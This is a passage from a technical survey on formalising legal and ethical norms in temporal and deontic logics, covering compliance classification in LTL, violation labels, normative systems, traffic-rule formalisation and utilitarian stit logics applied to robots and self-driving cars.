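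Every run is exactly one of violating, weakly compliant or fully compliant. Write *u* for ¬*C* ∧ *A*, the unauthorised collection of personal data, and *m* for ¬*C* ∧ *D*, the unauthorised collection of medical data. A run is violating if and only if it fails G ¬*m* or G (*u* → F *B*). If a run satisfies both formulas and *u* ever happens, it meets all three conditions for weak compliance. If it satisfies both and *u* never happens, it satisfies G (¬*u* ∧ ¬*m*), which is full compliance. No run can be both weakly and fully compliant, because weak compliance requires *u* to happen and full compliance excludes it.

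Comparing the two translations on a few simple runs shows how badly N1 to N4 fit the Act.

| Run | Status under the Act | N1 to N4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; *A* and *D* together, then *B* | Illegal | Accept | Violating |
| No order; *A*, then *B*; never *D* | Compensated violation | Reject (N4) | Weakly compliant |
| Order throughout; *A*, never *D* | Legal | Reject (N4) | Fully compliant |
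| Order throughout; neither *A* nor *D* | Legal | Reject (N2) | Fully compliant |

If the company had not collected the medical data, its run would have violated N4. The run therefore satisfies the formulas only because the company committed its one uncompensated offence. Governatori noticed that this happens because N3 and N4 together make F *A* and F *D* equivalent, but he considered the equivalence harmless for his purpose. He also conceded that his example refutes only one formalisation, which he called naive but extremely intuitive. The example is therefore good evidence against reading "permitted" as "eventually" but weak evidence against LTL.

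### What the classification leaves out

The three formulas also have faults. One later *B* compensates for every earlier *A*, so a company that illegally collects fifty sets of records and destroys one of them counts as weakly compliant. That verdict is correct only if *B* means that the company has destroyed everything it illegally collected. Otherwise each set needs its own pair of labels, and an LTL formula can contain only finitely many labels.

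There is also no deadline for destroying the data, so the company may keep them for ten years. Alechina and colleagues mention this and suggest a time limit, such as the next state. They also note that ¬*read* U *destroyed* would be a better version of *B*, because it requires that nobody reads the data before they are destroyed. LTL can express both corrections, so neither fault is a limitation of the language.

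A more serious limitation is that the formulas do not state which permissions are in force. In the Act, the rule about medical data depends on *permission* to collect personal data. In the formulas, it depends directly on the court order, because Alechina and colleagues had already worked out that a court order is the only source of that permission. If parliament amended the Act so that a person's consent also permitted the collection of personal data, the Act's rule about medical data would take on a new effect with the same wording, but someone would have to replace *C* in all six places where it occurs in the three formulas.

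Calling *A* permitted at a given moment if *A* happens then on some fully compliant run does not recover the permissions from the classes. (Counting weakly compliant runs as well would make unauthorised collection permitted, which is the error Governatori described.) Once the company has collected data illegally, no continuation of its run is fully compliant, so nothing would be permitted, not even destroying the data. Judging only the future part of the run avoids this result but ignores the destruction that the company still owes, so both approaches lose the contrary-to-duty obligation.

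Some permissions do not change which runs comply with a law. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) distinguishes permissions that a law states explicitly from those that exist only because nothing forbids the act. Nobody can violate either kind. If a law explicitly permits something that it did not forbid anyway, the same runs comply as before, although another rule may refer to that permission.

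Governatori had anticipated such a reply and called this kind of analysis useless. His first reason was that people have to work out which norms hold, and when, before they can write the formulas. The amendment shows that he was right. His second reason was that the check would always succeed, because the specification would come from the system being tested. This objection does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, which come from the Act. A company's software may well have runs that violate these formulas, and a model checker would find them.

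### A proof and a division of labour

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni partly agree with both sides of this dispute. They distinguish an LTL operator that behaves like an obligation, which Governatori thought impossible, from an LTL formula that describes the compliant runs, which Alechina and colleagues gave.

They prove that no temporal logic operator for obligation can be true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Suppose one existed. Its negation would mean that the obligation does not exist, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation would be true on every run. But at least one run complies with the obligation, and on that run both the operator and its negation would be true, which is a contradiction.

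The proof has little to do with time and would work for any logic with ordinary negation in which "true" has to coincide with "complied with". It shows that whether an obligation exists and whether it is complied with are different questions, so a single truth value cannot represent both.

An LTL formula can describe the compliant runs for many sets of norms. For a single rule that *p* is obligatory whenever *q* is true, the formula is G (*q* → *p*). For larger sets, Neufeld and colleagues use a program to produce the formula. They write the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a rule language that Governatori helped to develop, in which a rule applies unless an exception defeats it. For every combination of labels, a theorem prover works out which obligations are in force and whether a state with those labels meets them. The program then writes an LTL formula that excludes the combinations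 that violate an obligation. The number of combinations doubles with each label, to about a million for 20 labels, but the program has to run only once. People no longer need to do all the reasoning that Governatori described, but the program does it in a deontic logic, and the LTL formula contains only the result.

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble even for this method. In a philosophical example called the gentle murder, you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. A formula that requires full compliance rules out all killing, so the rule about gentleness has no effect. If weak compliance is enough, anyone may kill gently, and the rule against killing usually has no effect. Weak compliance suits a law under which compensation settles the matter, but not a moral prohibition.

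Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack there, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Every route to the market leads through at least one dangerous area. Under full compliance, the merchant could never leave its home area. Under weak compliance, the best route led through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them. The researchers selected these routes by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was not ready. They got the behaviour they wanted from a separate program that checks the norms at each step and, when it cannot satisfy them all, chooses the less serious violation.

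Dividing the runs into the three classes of Alechina and colleagues would not solve the merchant's problem, because a route through one dangerous area and a route through two are both weakly compliant. A planner could look for a fully compliant route first and settle for a weakly compliant one if there is none. To distinguish between the weakly compliant routes, it would also need to count violations, for example by marking the states or moves where they occur.

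Governatori has continued to reject temporal logic for this purpose. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) extended the objection to business processes. In a talk whose abstract appears on a conference page from 2017 or later (ACSW, *Professor Guido Governatori*), he argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or conflicts with the legally expected outcome. His claim fits the proof by Neufeld and colleagues if "modelling a norm" means representing the obligation itself. If it means sorting runs, the Privacy Act does not support his claim, because three LTL formulas sort the runs of that Act correctly once *B* is suitably defined.

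### Obligations as separate facts

A more recent approach separates what is obligatory from what happens. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) add operators for "obligatory" and "forbidden" to a temporal logic whose rules can have exceptions. They also weaken axiom D so that the same act may be both obligatory and forbidden at one moment, provided that the agent has already violated one of the two norms. In the gentle murder paradox, an agent that kills ought to kill gently, and therefore ought to kill, while killing remains forbidden. This is consistent in their logic because the agent has violated the prohibition.

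One test of the logic is a version of Chisholm's puzzle set in a pandemic. Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative, and anyone who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month. A device called a repeater renews the duty to quarantine at every step until the negative test, even after a violation, and another rule can cancel the duty if the lockdown ends. The fine is due because quarantine was obligatory and the person was not in it, and the logic can state both facts without contradiction.

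Soldà and colleagues show that a restricted class of these rules, which covers all their examples, translates into LTL formulas of manageable size. The translation treats "quarantine is obligatory" and "the person is in quarantine" as separate atomic propositions. LTL does not require the two to have the same truth value, so a run can contain violations.

The same device works in the corridor. Let *duty* label the states in which robot A must give way. A violation is then *duty* ∧ *early*, and

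G ((*duty* ∧ *early*) → F *report*)

is a real requirement, which fails if A breaks its orders and never reports it. Yet LTL treats *duty* as a mere label. If B's owner gives A permission to go first, LTL has no rule by which the permission cancels the duty, so the engineer has to write that rule into the model or derive it in a deontic logic.

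## Rules that mark behaviour as compliant or in violation

Much of the software that checks agents against rules relies on labels such as *duty*. A person or a program decides what breaks a rule and labels it, and the model checker treats that label like any other fact. The label can be attached to a moment in a run, to the internal state of one agent or to a move, and this choice affects which properties the checker can verify.

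### A label for violations

The simplest version adds one atomic proposition, *viol*, which is true whenever someone is breaking a rule. Suppose the constructed corridor has the rule "A may not go while B is still waiting". Then *viol* is true exactly when A goes before B is through. "A ought to wait" now means that, on every run from the present state, if A does not wait, *viol* is immediately true. A can still go, in which case the run contains a violation but no contradiction. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, report that Lorini expressed obligations with a time dimension using variables that stand for violations.

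If every available action violates some rule, *viol* is true whatever A does, and the definition gives A conflicting obligations to wait and to go. ATL, the logic of what agents can enforce, can express a test for this. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬*viol* means that A can avoid violations forever, and it is true in the corridor because A can always wait. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (G ¬*viol* ∧ F (A through)), which needs the larger logic ATL\*, means that A can avoid violations forever and also guarantee that it eventually gets through. This is false because B may never move.

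### Permitted and forbidden states

A single label does not show which agent is at fault. Raimondi and Lomuscio's *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's* uses a model by Lomuscio and Sergot that divides each agent's local states into green (allowed) and red (faulty). The formula Oᵢ φ is true if φ holds in every reachable global state where agent *i*'s local state is green.

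In the corridor, A can go early, slip and end up where it started, so A needs extra local states that record the early move. With these states, O_A ¬crash is true, because a crash happens only if A goes early. O_B ¬crash is false, because B can crash without having broken any rule.

Oᵢ φ has the same truth value in every state, because its definition always refers to the same set of green states. The operator therefore cannot by itself express a duty that arises only after a violation. An engineer can still use "red" as a label in an ordinary temporal formula, for example to require that A report whenever it has entered a red state.

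Raimondi and Lomuscio combine O with an operator for knowledge. The formula K̂ᵢʲ φ means that agent *i* knows φ on the assumption that agent *j* is working correctly. They test this on the bit transmission problem, in which a sender must send one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit and then keeps sending acknowledgements.

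They gave the receiver two different faults. In one model it may fail to acknowledge a bit that it has received. In the other it may acknowledge a bit that it has not received. The requirement was

AG (*ack* → K_S (K_R (*bit* = 0) ∨ K_R (*bit* = 1))),

which means that whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

| Receiver's fault | Sender knows | Sender knows, assuming a correct receiver |
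|---|---|---|
| May fail to acknowledge | True | True |
| May acknowledge without having the bit | False | True |

A missing acknowledgement only delays the sender, while a false one can mislead it. The check took about 0.05 seconds and 4.5 megabytes on a 1.2 GHz computer. Raimondi and Lomuscio give the model's size as about four million, but this figure comes from squaring the number of combinations of local states and actions, which is roughly 2,000, so the example is small.

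### Forbidden moves

Labels can also go on moves, and then an early move counts as a violation even if A slips and the state does not change. A set of forbidden moves is often called a social law or a normative system. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, credit Ågotnes and colleagues with a logic for asking whether a property is guaranteed if only some agents comply. A checker can test this by removing only the forbidden moves of the compliant agents and checking the model that remains.

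The present rule lets B wait forever. Suppose we add a rule that B may not wait before it has passed through the corridor.

| Who is sure to comply | No crash | B gets through with probability 1 | A can get through with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only A | Yes | No | No |
| Only B | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Safety depends on A alone, so A's owner can rule out a crash without knowing anything about B. Progress depends on both A and B. In the third row, A can still get through by choosing to wait for B, but nothing guarantees that it will.

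Now suppose that A must report any early move within two steps:

G (*early* → (X *report* ∨ XX *report*)).

If A goes early and reports at the next step, it has broken the rule about waiting but kept the rule about reporting. One report can cover two violations. If A goes early at steps 0 and 1 and reports at step 2, the formula is satisfied, so an owner who wants a separate report for each violation has to count them. A more serious problem is that if a crash leaves A unable to transmit, A cannot meet its duty to report the violation that matters most. The checker would find this counterexample in the run where both robots go at the first step. Another party, such as a controller that watches the corridor, would have to make the report.

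Rong and Ding label each agent's own actions instead of joint moves. At every stage, each agent has at least one allowed action, and whether an action is allowed does not depend on what the other agents do at the same moment. A's early move is therefore a violation whether or not B goes too. Their logic can also express a legal power, which is the ability to change what someone ought to do from the next step on. B's owner has such a power if it can release A from the duty to wait. The release takes effect at the next step, so it cannot legalise a move A is already making.

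### Preventing violations or punishing them

A designer can also make violations impossible. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, label actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and replace every transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the system in its current state. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must get past obstacles at an airport and take off. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each of six queries took between 41 and 116 milliseconds.

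The short times are not very informative, because each additional obstacle extends the aircraft's path only a little. The queries also do not test the obligations. The aircraft is obliged to move into take-off mode if it meets no obstacle, but the take-off query checks only whether some run includes a take-off, so an aircraft that could also stand still forever would pass.

In the corridor, the same method would delete both of A's early moves, so no crash could happen whatever B did. The rule about reporting would hold trivially, since there would be nothing to report. But if B broke down at its end of the corridor, A could never pass, even in an emergency. Raimondi and Lomuscio consider it infeasible to build in constraints against every unwanted situation. They prefer to allow faults that are not critical and check what still holds when they occur. Prevention also requires control over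 the agent, which a company has over its own robots but not over another company's.

Under a fine, the agent can still choose whether to comply. Suppose again that A has two steps in which to get through and that B, while waiting, goes with probability 0.2 at each step. Arriving in time is worth 1 to A, each early move brings a fine *f*, and a crash has no penalty except that A arrives late.

| A's policy | In time | Expected early moves | Best for A if *f* is |
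|---|---|---|---|
| Go at every step until through | 0.7776 | 1.08 | below 0.097 |
| Wait, then go | 0.7524 | 0.82 | between 0.097 and 0.72 |
| Go only once B is through | 0.162 | 0 | above 0.72 |

A moderate fine only postpones the violation by one step, so a crash remains possible. To make A comply, the fine has to exceed 0.72, the chance that an early move at the last step succeeds. If inspectors notice only one early move in four, the fine has to exceed 2.88. These thresholds also depend on the deadline and B's habits, whereas a lock works regardless of either.

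Gasparini and colleagues warn against using penalties to measure how bad a violation is. If a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, adding up the penalties makes one murder as bad as 50 robberies. They instead rank norms by severity, though some norms may be incomparable. One situation is better than another if it complies with some norm that the other violates, and every norm that it alone violates is less severe than that one.

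In one example, a drone, a helicopter and a boat patrol the sea. The drone must monitor an area and must not reveal its location. If the drone does not monitor, the helicopter must. One of the three must intercept any intruder, and if none does, one must send a report. Suppose failing to intercept is more severe than either of the drone's violations. If the drone intercepts while the helicopter monitors, the drone breaks two norms, by not monitoring and by revealing its location. If the drone keeps monitoring and the patrol only reports the intruder, the patrol breaks one. The first situation is still better, because no number of lesser violations outweighs a more severe one. A model checker can then test whether the patrol can always intercept or report intruders without any violation above a chosen level of severity.

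### A traffic rule from statute to formula

Unlike the corridor's rules, laws are usually not precise from the start. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) point out that engineers describe a vehicle by its position, velocity and acceleration, while traffic rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make such concepts precise and to generate code that monitors compliance.

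In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated a set of German motorway rules into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits and operators about the past to the usual temporal operators. They collected the relevant law, court decisions and legal commentary, restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could review, defined the facts it mentions, and combined these facts into a formula.

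Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation deals with the distance between vehicles. In simplified notation, their formula for it is

G ((*ahead in same lane* ∧ ¬Once^≤3s *cut-in starts*) → *safe distance*).

"Once^≤3s" means "at some time in the last three seconds". The car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane, except that it has three seconds to restore the distance after another vehicle cuts in.

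Maierhofer and colleagues define a safe distance as one that prevents a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the car drives at speed *v* and the vehicle ahead at speed *v*ₚ, the distance must be greater than

*v*² / 2*a* − *v*ₚ² / 2*a*ₚ + *vt*,

where *a* and *a*ₚ are their strongest possible decelerations and *t* is the car's reaction time. The researchers set *a* to 10 m/s², *a*ₚ to 10.5 m/s² and *t* to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles drive at 36 metres per second, or 130 km/h, the result is about 14 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be 39 metres. The verdict on a driver therefore depends heavily on a number that the programmer has to choose.

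The researchers checked the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not exceed the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop; do not reverse or turn; leave an emergency lane | 100% each |
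| All of these rules | 36.56% |

A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits an automated car better than a human driver. A longer reaction time would have required larger distances between vehicles, so even fewer would have complied. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.27 per cent, and 63.44 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than two per cent can have broken more than one. Very few drivers therefore both followed too closely and drove too fast.

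The perfect scores come from situations that never arose, such as a U-turn on the motorway. These scores show that the formulas raise no false alarms when the situation is absent, but not that the formulas would catch a real violation. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, report a similar effect for stop signs. Their formula requires a vehicle to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line before crossing it. About 90 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate must have been lower among those that did. Many drivers rolled slowly across the line, and some stopped on it or just after it.

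A formula can also contain plain mistakes. The motorway paper's printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the vehicle is braking, then it brakes abruptly without reason", but it should use "and" instead of "if … then". Under this definition, a vehicle that is not braking at all counts as braking unnecessarily and so breaks the rule. The researchers' program probably did not contain this mistake, because the reported compliance was 95 per cent.

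### Exceptions and conflicts

The rule against driving faster than traffic to the left has several exceptions. A driver may pass a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion on the right at a slightly higher speed, and different rules apply beside a broad lane marking or on an access ramp. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote the general rule and its exceptions as a single long formula. Defeasible logic keeps them separate and specifies which prevails when they conflict.

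The corridor could have three such rules:

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Prevails over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | B is still waiting | A may not go | |
| *r*₂ | B has reported a breakdown | A may go | *r*₁ |
| *r*₃ | A person is in the corridor | A may not go | *r*₂ |

If B is waiting and nothing else is known, A may not go. If B then reports a breakdown, *r*₂ defeats *r*₁ and A may go. If a person then enters the corridor, *r*₃ defeats *r*₂ and A may not go. In ordinary logic a new fact never removes a conclusion, so the breakdown would produce a contradiction. In defeasible logic, if nobody had specified which of *r*₁ and *r*₂ prevails, neither conclusion would follow.

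An LTL formula can give the same verdicts:

G ((*person* ∨ (*B waiting* ∧ ¬*breakdown*)) → ¬*A goes*).

But, as with the formulas for the Privacy Act, someone has to rewrite it whenever the rules gain an exception. It also requires a definite answer to whether B has broken down, whereas *r*₁ applies until someone establishes the exception, so A still has to wait if it has heard nothing from B.

Several projects deal with conflicts in traffic law. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes work that assigns priorities to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to turn each traffic rule into a timed automaton and run the automata in parallel to find rules that may conflict.

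Rules can also block each other without contradicting each other. Maierhofer and colleagues mention that in some countries, right of way is undetermined when vehicles reach an uncontrolled intersection from all sides at once. If each driver must give way to the right, four cars that arrive together all have to wait. Waiting breaks no rule, so a search for contradictions finds nothing. A check that some car eventually crosses would return the run in which all four wait forever as a counterexample. Ranking the rules by priority does not help, because all four drivers are following the same rule. They need something that treats them differently, such as a traffic light.

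### Laws on AI and personal data

Laws for organisations raise further difficulties. According to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025), a formal version of the European Union's AI Act would have to express time, exceptions, vague terms, and the actions and beliefs of particular agents, as well as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Under Article 20, for example, a provider must take corrective action if it believes, or has reason to believe, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act. A model that records only whether the system actually conforms would apply this duty in the wrong cases. A violation can also create a duty for someone other than the violator. If a body that assesses AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment.

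Lawniczak tested several deontic logics in Isabelle. A logic with conditional obligations handled the prohibitions in Article 5 and selected duties that arise after a violation. Isabelle's tools proved the conclusions that should follow and found counterexamples to those that should not. Duties of particular agents were harder to handle. For one logic, the tools could not confirm that the rules were consistent, and for two simpler alternatives, they found only models with at most one or two possible worlds. The experiments did not yet cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

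To fit the pattern of Chisholm's puzzle, one translation added a rule that the Act does not contain: a provider "must not" take corrective action if its system complies. According to a note in the paper, "need not" may be more appropriate. Under "must not", a provider that improved a compliant system as a precaution would break the law.

Mistakes of this kind are easier to catch when lawyers are involved and the law is consulted. But López and Hildebrandt found that most research on checking business processes produced only prototypes, did not involve users such as legal specialists, and did not consider changes in the law. They also report that tools from a spin-off of their own project are now widely used in Danish government organisations.

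A different approach has language models make the legal judgement. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) studies Article 16 of Japan's law on personal information. A company may use personal data only for its stated purpose, unless the person has consented in advance or an exception applies, for example to protect someone's life when consent is hard to obtain. The paper compares one language model that judged each case alone with a team of four, in which three analysed the law, the business context and the risks, and the fourth made the decision. All of them used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, so the results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

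| Type of case (50 of each) | One model | Team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly within the stated purpose | 16% | 90% |
| Clear violation | 100% | 100% |
| Outside the purpose, but with consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All cases | 51% | 72% |

The single model's perfect score on violations is less impressive because it also rejected most of the lawful cases. On the ambiguous cases, both did worse than coin tosses would on average. The cases with consent are the most informative because the law settles them completely. A program that applied the article's conditions to correctly labelled facts would have got all 50 right. The program would not have helped with the ambiguous cases, where the difficulty is deciding whether a use falls within the stated purpose, and so which label is correct.

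## Obligation as what the best available actions guarantee

Dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in a 2001 book, derives obligations from numerical values given to every possible course of events. It uses these values to find an agent's best actions, and the agent ought to ensure whatever all of those actions guarantee. A label such as *duty* or *viol*, by contrast, only records what somebody has already decided. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted DAU to self-driving cars and wrote the first model checker for it.

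### What an action guarantees

DAU treats time as a tree whose branching points are called moments. A history is one complete branch, and many histories usually pass through the present moment. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. At the start of the constructed corridor example, A's action "wait" contains every history on which A waits at the first step, whatever B does and whether or not anyone slips.

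"Stit" is short for "sees to it that". An agent α sees to it that φ, written [α cstit: φ], if φ is true on every history in the action α takes. The *c* stands for Brian Chellas, a logician. Unlike ATL, stit concerns the action the agent actually takes. By this definition, an agent also sees to things that nobody could have prevented. A second, "deliberative" operator, [α dstit: φ], excludes these by also requiring φ to be false on some other history through the same moment.

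By waiting, A sees to it in both senses that no crash happens at the next step. By going, A sees to neither a crash nor the absence of one, because whether a crash happens then depends on B.

### Values and dominance

Suppose the value of a history in the corridor depends only on the first joint move. The value is 2 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if neither does and −10 if both do.

| | B goes | B waits |
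|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10 | 2 |
| A waits | 2 | 0 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good against every choice the other agents could make, and the reverse is not true. An action is at least as good as another against a given choice if its worst history under that choice has at least the value of the other action's best history. The best actions are those that no other action dominates. Agent α ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙[α cstit: φ], if every best action guarantees φ.

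A does better by waiting if B goes and by going if B waits, so neither action dominates the other and both count as best. Since going does not guarantee that there is no crash, A has no obligation to avoid a crash at the next step. Lowering the value of a crash from −10 to −1,000,000 would not create this obligation, because dominance depends only on which values are higher, not by how much.

A does have an obligation if going never has an advantage. Suppose A has orders to let B through first, so the designer assigns −1 to histories on which A goes alone. Waiting is now better whatever B does, so A ought to wait and ought to avoid a crash. Both obligations still hold on histories where A goes anyway, because an agent's obligations in DAU depend only on the moment. Whether the agent meets them also depends on its action, so DAU can describe a violation without contradiction.

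In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formal definition, an agent is permitted φ if it has no obligation to ensure that φ is false. They explain permission as the ability to ensure φ without violating any obligation, but the definition is weaker than that. With the original values, A is permitted to crash even though it cannot ensure a crash by itself, because the definition only requires that some best action leaves a crash possible.

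### Groups and conditions

The two robots together do have an obligation to avoid a crash. A group's actions are the joint moves of its members, and here nobody outside the group has a choice. The best joint moves are the two in which exactly one robot goes, and both guarantee no crash at the next step. So the pair ought to see to it that exactly one robot goes, but the logic doesn't determine which one.

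If both robots go, the pair has violated its obligation, although neither robot has violated one of its own. Giving B priority does not solve this. Suppose a history is worth 2 if B goes alone but only 1 if A goes alone. The pair now has a single best joint move, in which B goes and A waits. But A still has no obligation to wait, because going is better if B waits. Rong and Ding doubt that the law should demand such coordinated acts, since legal duties apply to individual agents.

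A conditional obligation, ⊙([α cstit: φ]/ψ), compares actions only on the histories where ψ is true. On condition that B goes, waiting has value 2 and going has value −10, so A ought to avoid a crash. On condition that B waits, A ought to go. The first obligation differs from "if B goes, A ought to avoid a crash", which is false on the histories where B goes because the unconditional obligation in it still compares actions on all histories. The robots choose simultaneously, so the conditional obligation helps A only if A can predict what B will do.

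The condition limits which histories the logic compares to find the best action, but that action must still guarantee φ on all its histories, including those where the condition fails. On condition that B waits, A's only best action is to go, and going leads to a crash on the histories where B goes too. So A has no obligation to avoid a crash on condition that B waits, even though no crash can happen at the next step if B waits.

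### Expected values

If A knows how often B goes, it can weigh the risks. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced expected act utilitarianism (EAU) in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. In EAU, the best actions are those with the highest expected value, assuming the agent continues to choose as well as possible. As in DAU, the agent ought to ensure whatever all its best actions guarantee. The content of an obligation may now be a PCTL formula, which states a bound on a probability.

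If B goes with probability *p*, going is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p* to A, and waiting is worth 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/7.

| Probability that B goes | A goes | A waits | A ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.1 | go |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | go |
| 1/7 | 0.29 | 0.29 | do neither in particular |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | wait |

When *p* is above 1/7, A ought to wait and so ought to avoid a crash at the next step. When *p* is below 1/7, A ought to go, even though the risk of a crash may be as high as 14 per cent. Unlike in DAU, what A ought to do now depends heavily on the exact value of a crash. If that value were −100 instead of −10, A would have to wait whenever *p* exceeded 1/52.

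When a history's value is the discounted sum of its rewards, the best actions in EAU are exactly those that value iteration finds in a Markov decision process. Any agent trained to maximise expected reward therefore has obligations in this sense, whether or not its designer thought about them.

### Checking for an obligation

The 2021 model checker works on a stit automaton, which is a transition system with a weight on each move and a rule for combining the weights into the value of a history. The rule may take the lowest weight, a discounted sum or the long-run average. For example, if each weight is the time left before a possible collision, the lowest weight measures how close a history comes to a collision. The algorithm decides whether the agent ought to ensure φ as follows.

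1. For each available action, it builds a version of the automaton in which every history starts with that action.
2. It computes the highest and lowest values of any history in that version.
3. It discards an action if some other action's lowest value is above this action's highest value.
4. For each remaining action, it uses an ordinary CTL\* model checker to test whether φ is true on all histories that start with it. The agent has the obligation if every test succeeds.

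Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the running time as O(2σ(|T| + *c* + |T| · 2^|φ|)), where |T| is the size of the automaton, σ is the largest number of moves out of any state, and *c* is the time needed to find the highest and lowest values. Apart from *c*, this is about the time taken by one ordinary check for each action. But *c* can be large when the value is the lowest weight, because their method then examines every cycle that contains no smaller cycle, and a graph can have exponentially many of these. For conditional obligations, it must be clear within a fixed number of steps τ whether the condition is true, and the running time grows with σ^τ.

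Step 3 compares the whole range of values for each action, whereas DAU compares actions separately for each choice of the other agents, so the results can differ. Suppose A has a warning light, and switching it on adds 1 to the value whatever B does.

| | B goes | B waits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Light on | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |

By DAU's definition, A ought to switch the light on. But the two actions' ranges overlap, so step 3 keeps both and the algorithm reports no such obligation. Although the algorithm can miss an obligation, it never reports a false one. Step 3 discards an action only if its highest value is below another action's lowest, which makes it worse whatever the other agents choose. The algorithm can report a false permission, because a permission is the absence of a contrary obligation. Here it would report that A may leave the light off. If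 no other agent has a choice, the range test agrees with the definition except when there are ties.

A positive result means that the agent has the obligation, but the agent may still violate it. The algorithm examines only the available actions and the values of their histories, so if A ought to wait, the check succeeds even if A's program always makes it go. To find out whether A meets the obligation, an engineer has to hold the program's choices fixed and check φ in the usual way. The notation can obscure this distinction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a formula that literally means that an agent sees to everything it ought to see to, but their proof shows only that the agent has an available action that would do so.

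### A controller on the highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried their checker on a published controller that lets a car merge onto and leave a highway. No collisions happen if every car uses this controller, but their model allows for other cars that don't, so a collision is possible from almost every state.

They first checked three missions: at least one run takes the car onto the highway, at least one reaches the exit lane within four steps, and at least one has no collisions. The model satisfies all three, but this is a weak result because each mission requires only one suitable run.

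The car has no obligation to avoid a collision, even at the next step, because none of its actions can prevent another driver from hitting it. It has no obligation never to collide even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because its best actions would still have to rule out a collision on every history, as in the case of A when B waits.

A second model includes another car's choices and removes most of the moves that lead to a collision. In the state where the car passes a highway entry, a collision now happens only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. "Defensive driving" here means not proceeding until the other car grants the right of way.

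| In the state where the car passes an entry | First model | Second model, yielding weighted heavily | Second model, changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May refrain from defensive driving | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| May deliberately drive non-defensively | No | No | Yes |

The first model's permission to refrain is trivial because every run from that state is defensive. The car has no alternative, so it cannot drive defensively on purpose.

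Only the weights differ between the last two columns. Under the new weights, refusing to yield is one of the best actions, which permits aggressive driving and removes the obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. The three missions do not depend on the weights, so checking only the missions would have revealed no difference.

Too much courtesy can also be a problem. In the first model, an ambulance has permission to leave the highway early. In the second, the weights can make courteous cruising the only best action after a courteous merge, so the ambulance may lose that permission.

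### Right of way and other people's accidents

The same paper examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and not waiting forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of the six rules. They left out the rules on areas with limited visibility and on avoiding accidents without causing new ones because they considered them too vague.

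Even short rules can be interpreted in more than one way. "Do not hit someone from behind" may mean that a car ought to ensure there is no such collision, an obligation that disappears when a collision is inevitable. Or it may mean that the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing one, an obligation it can still meet when it has no way to stop.

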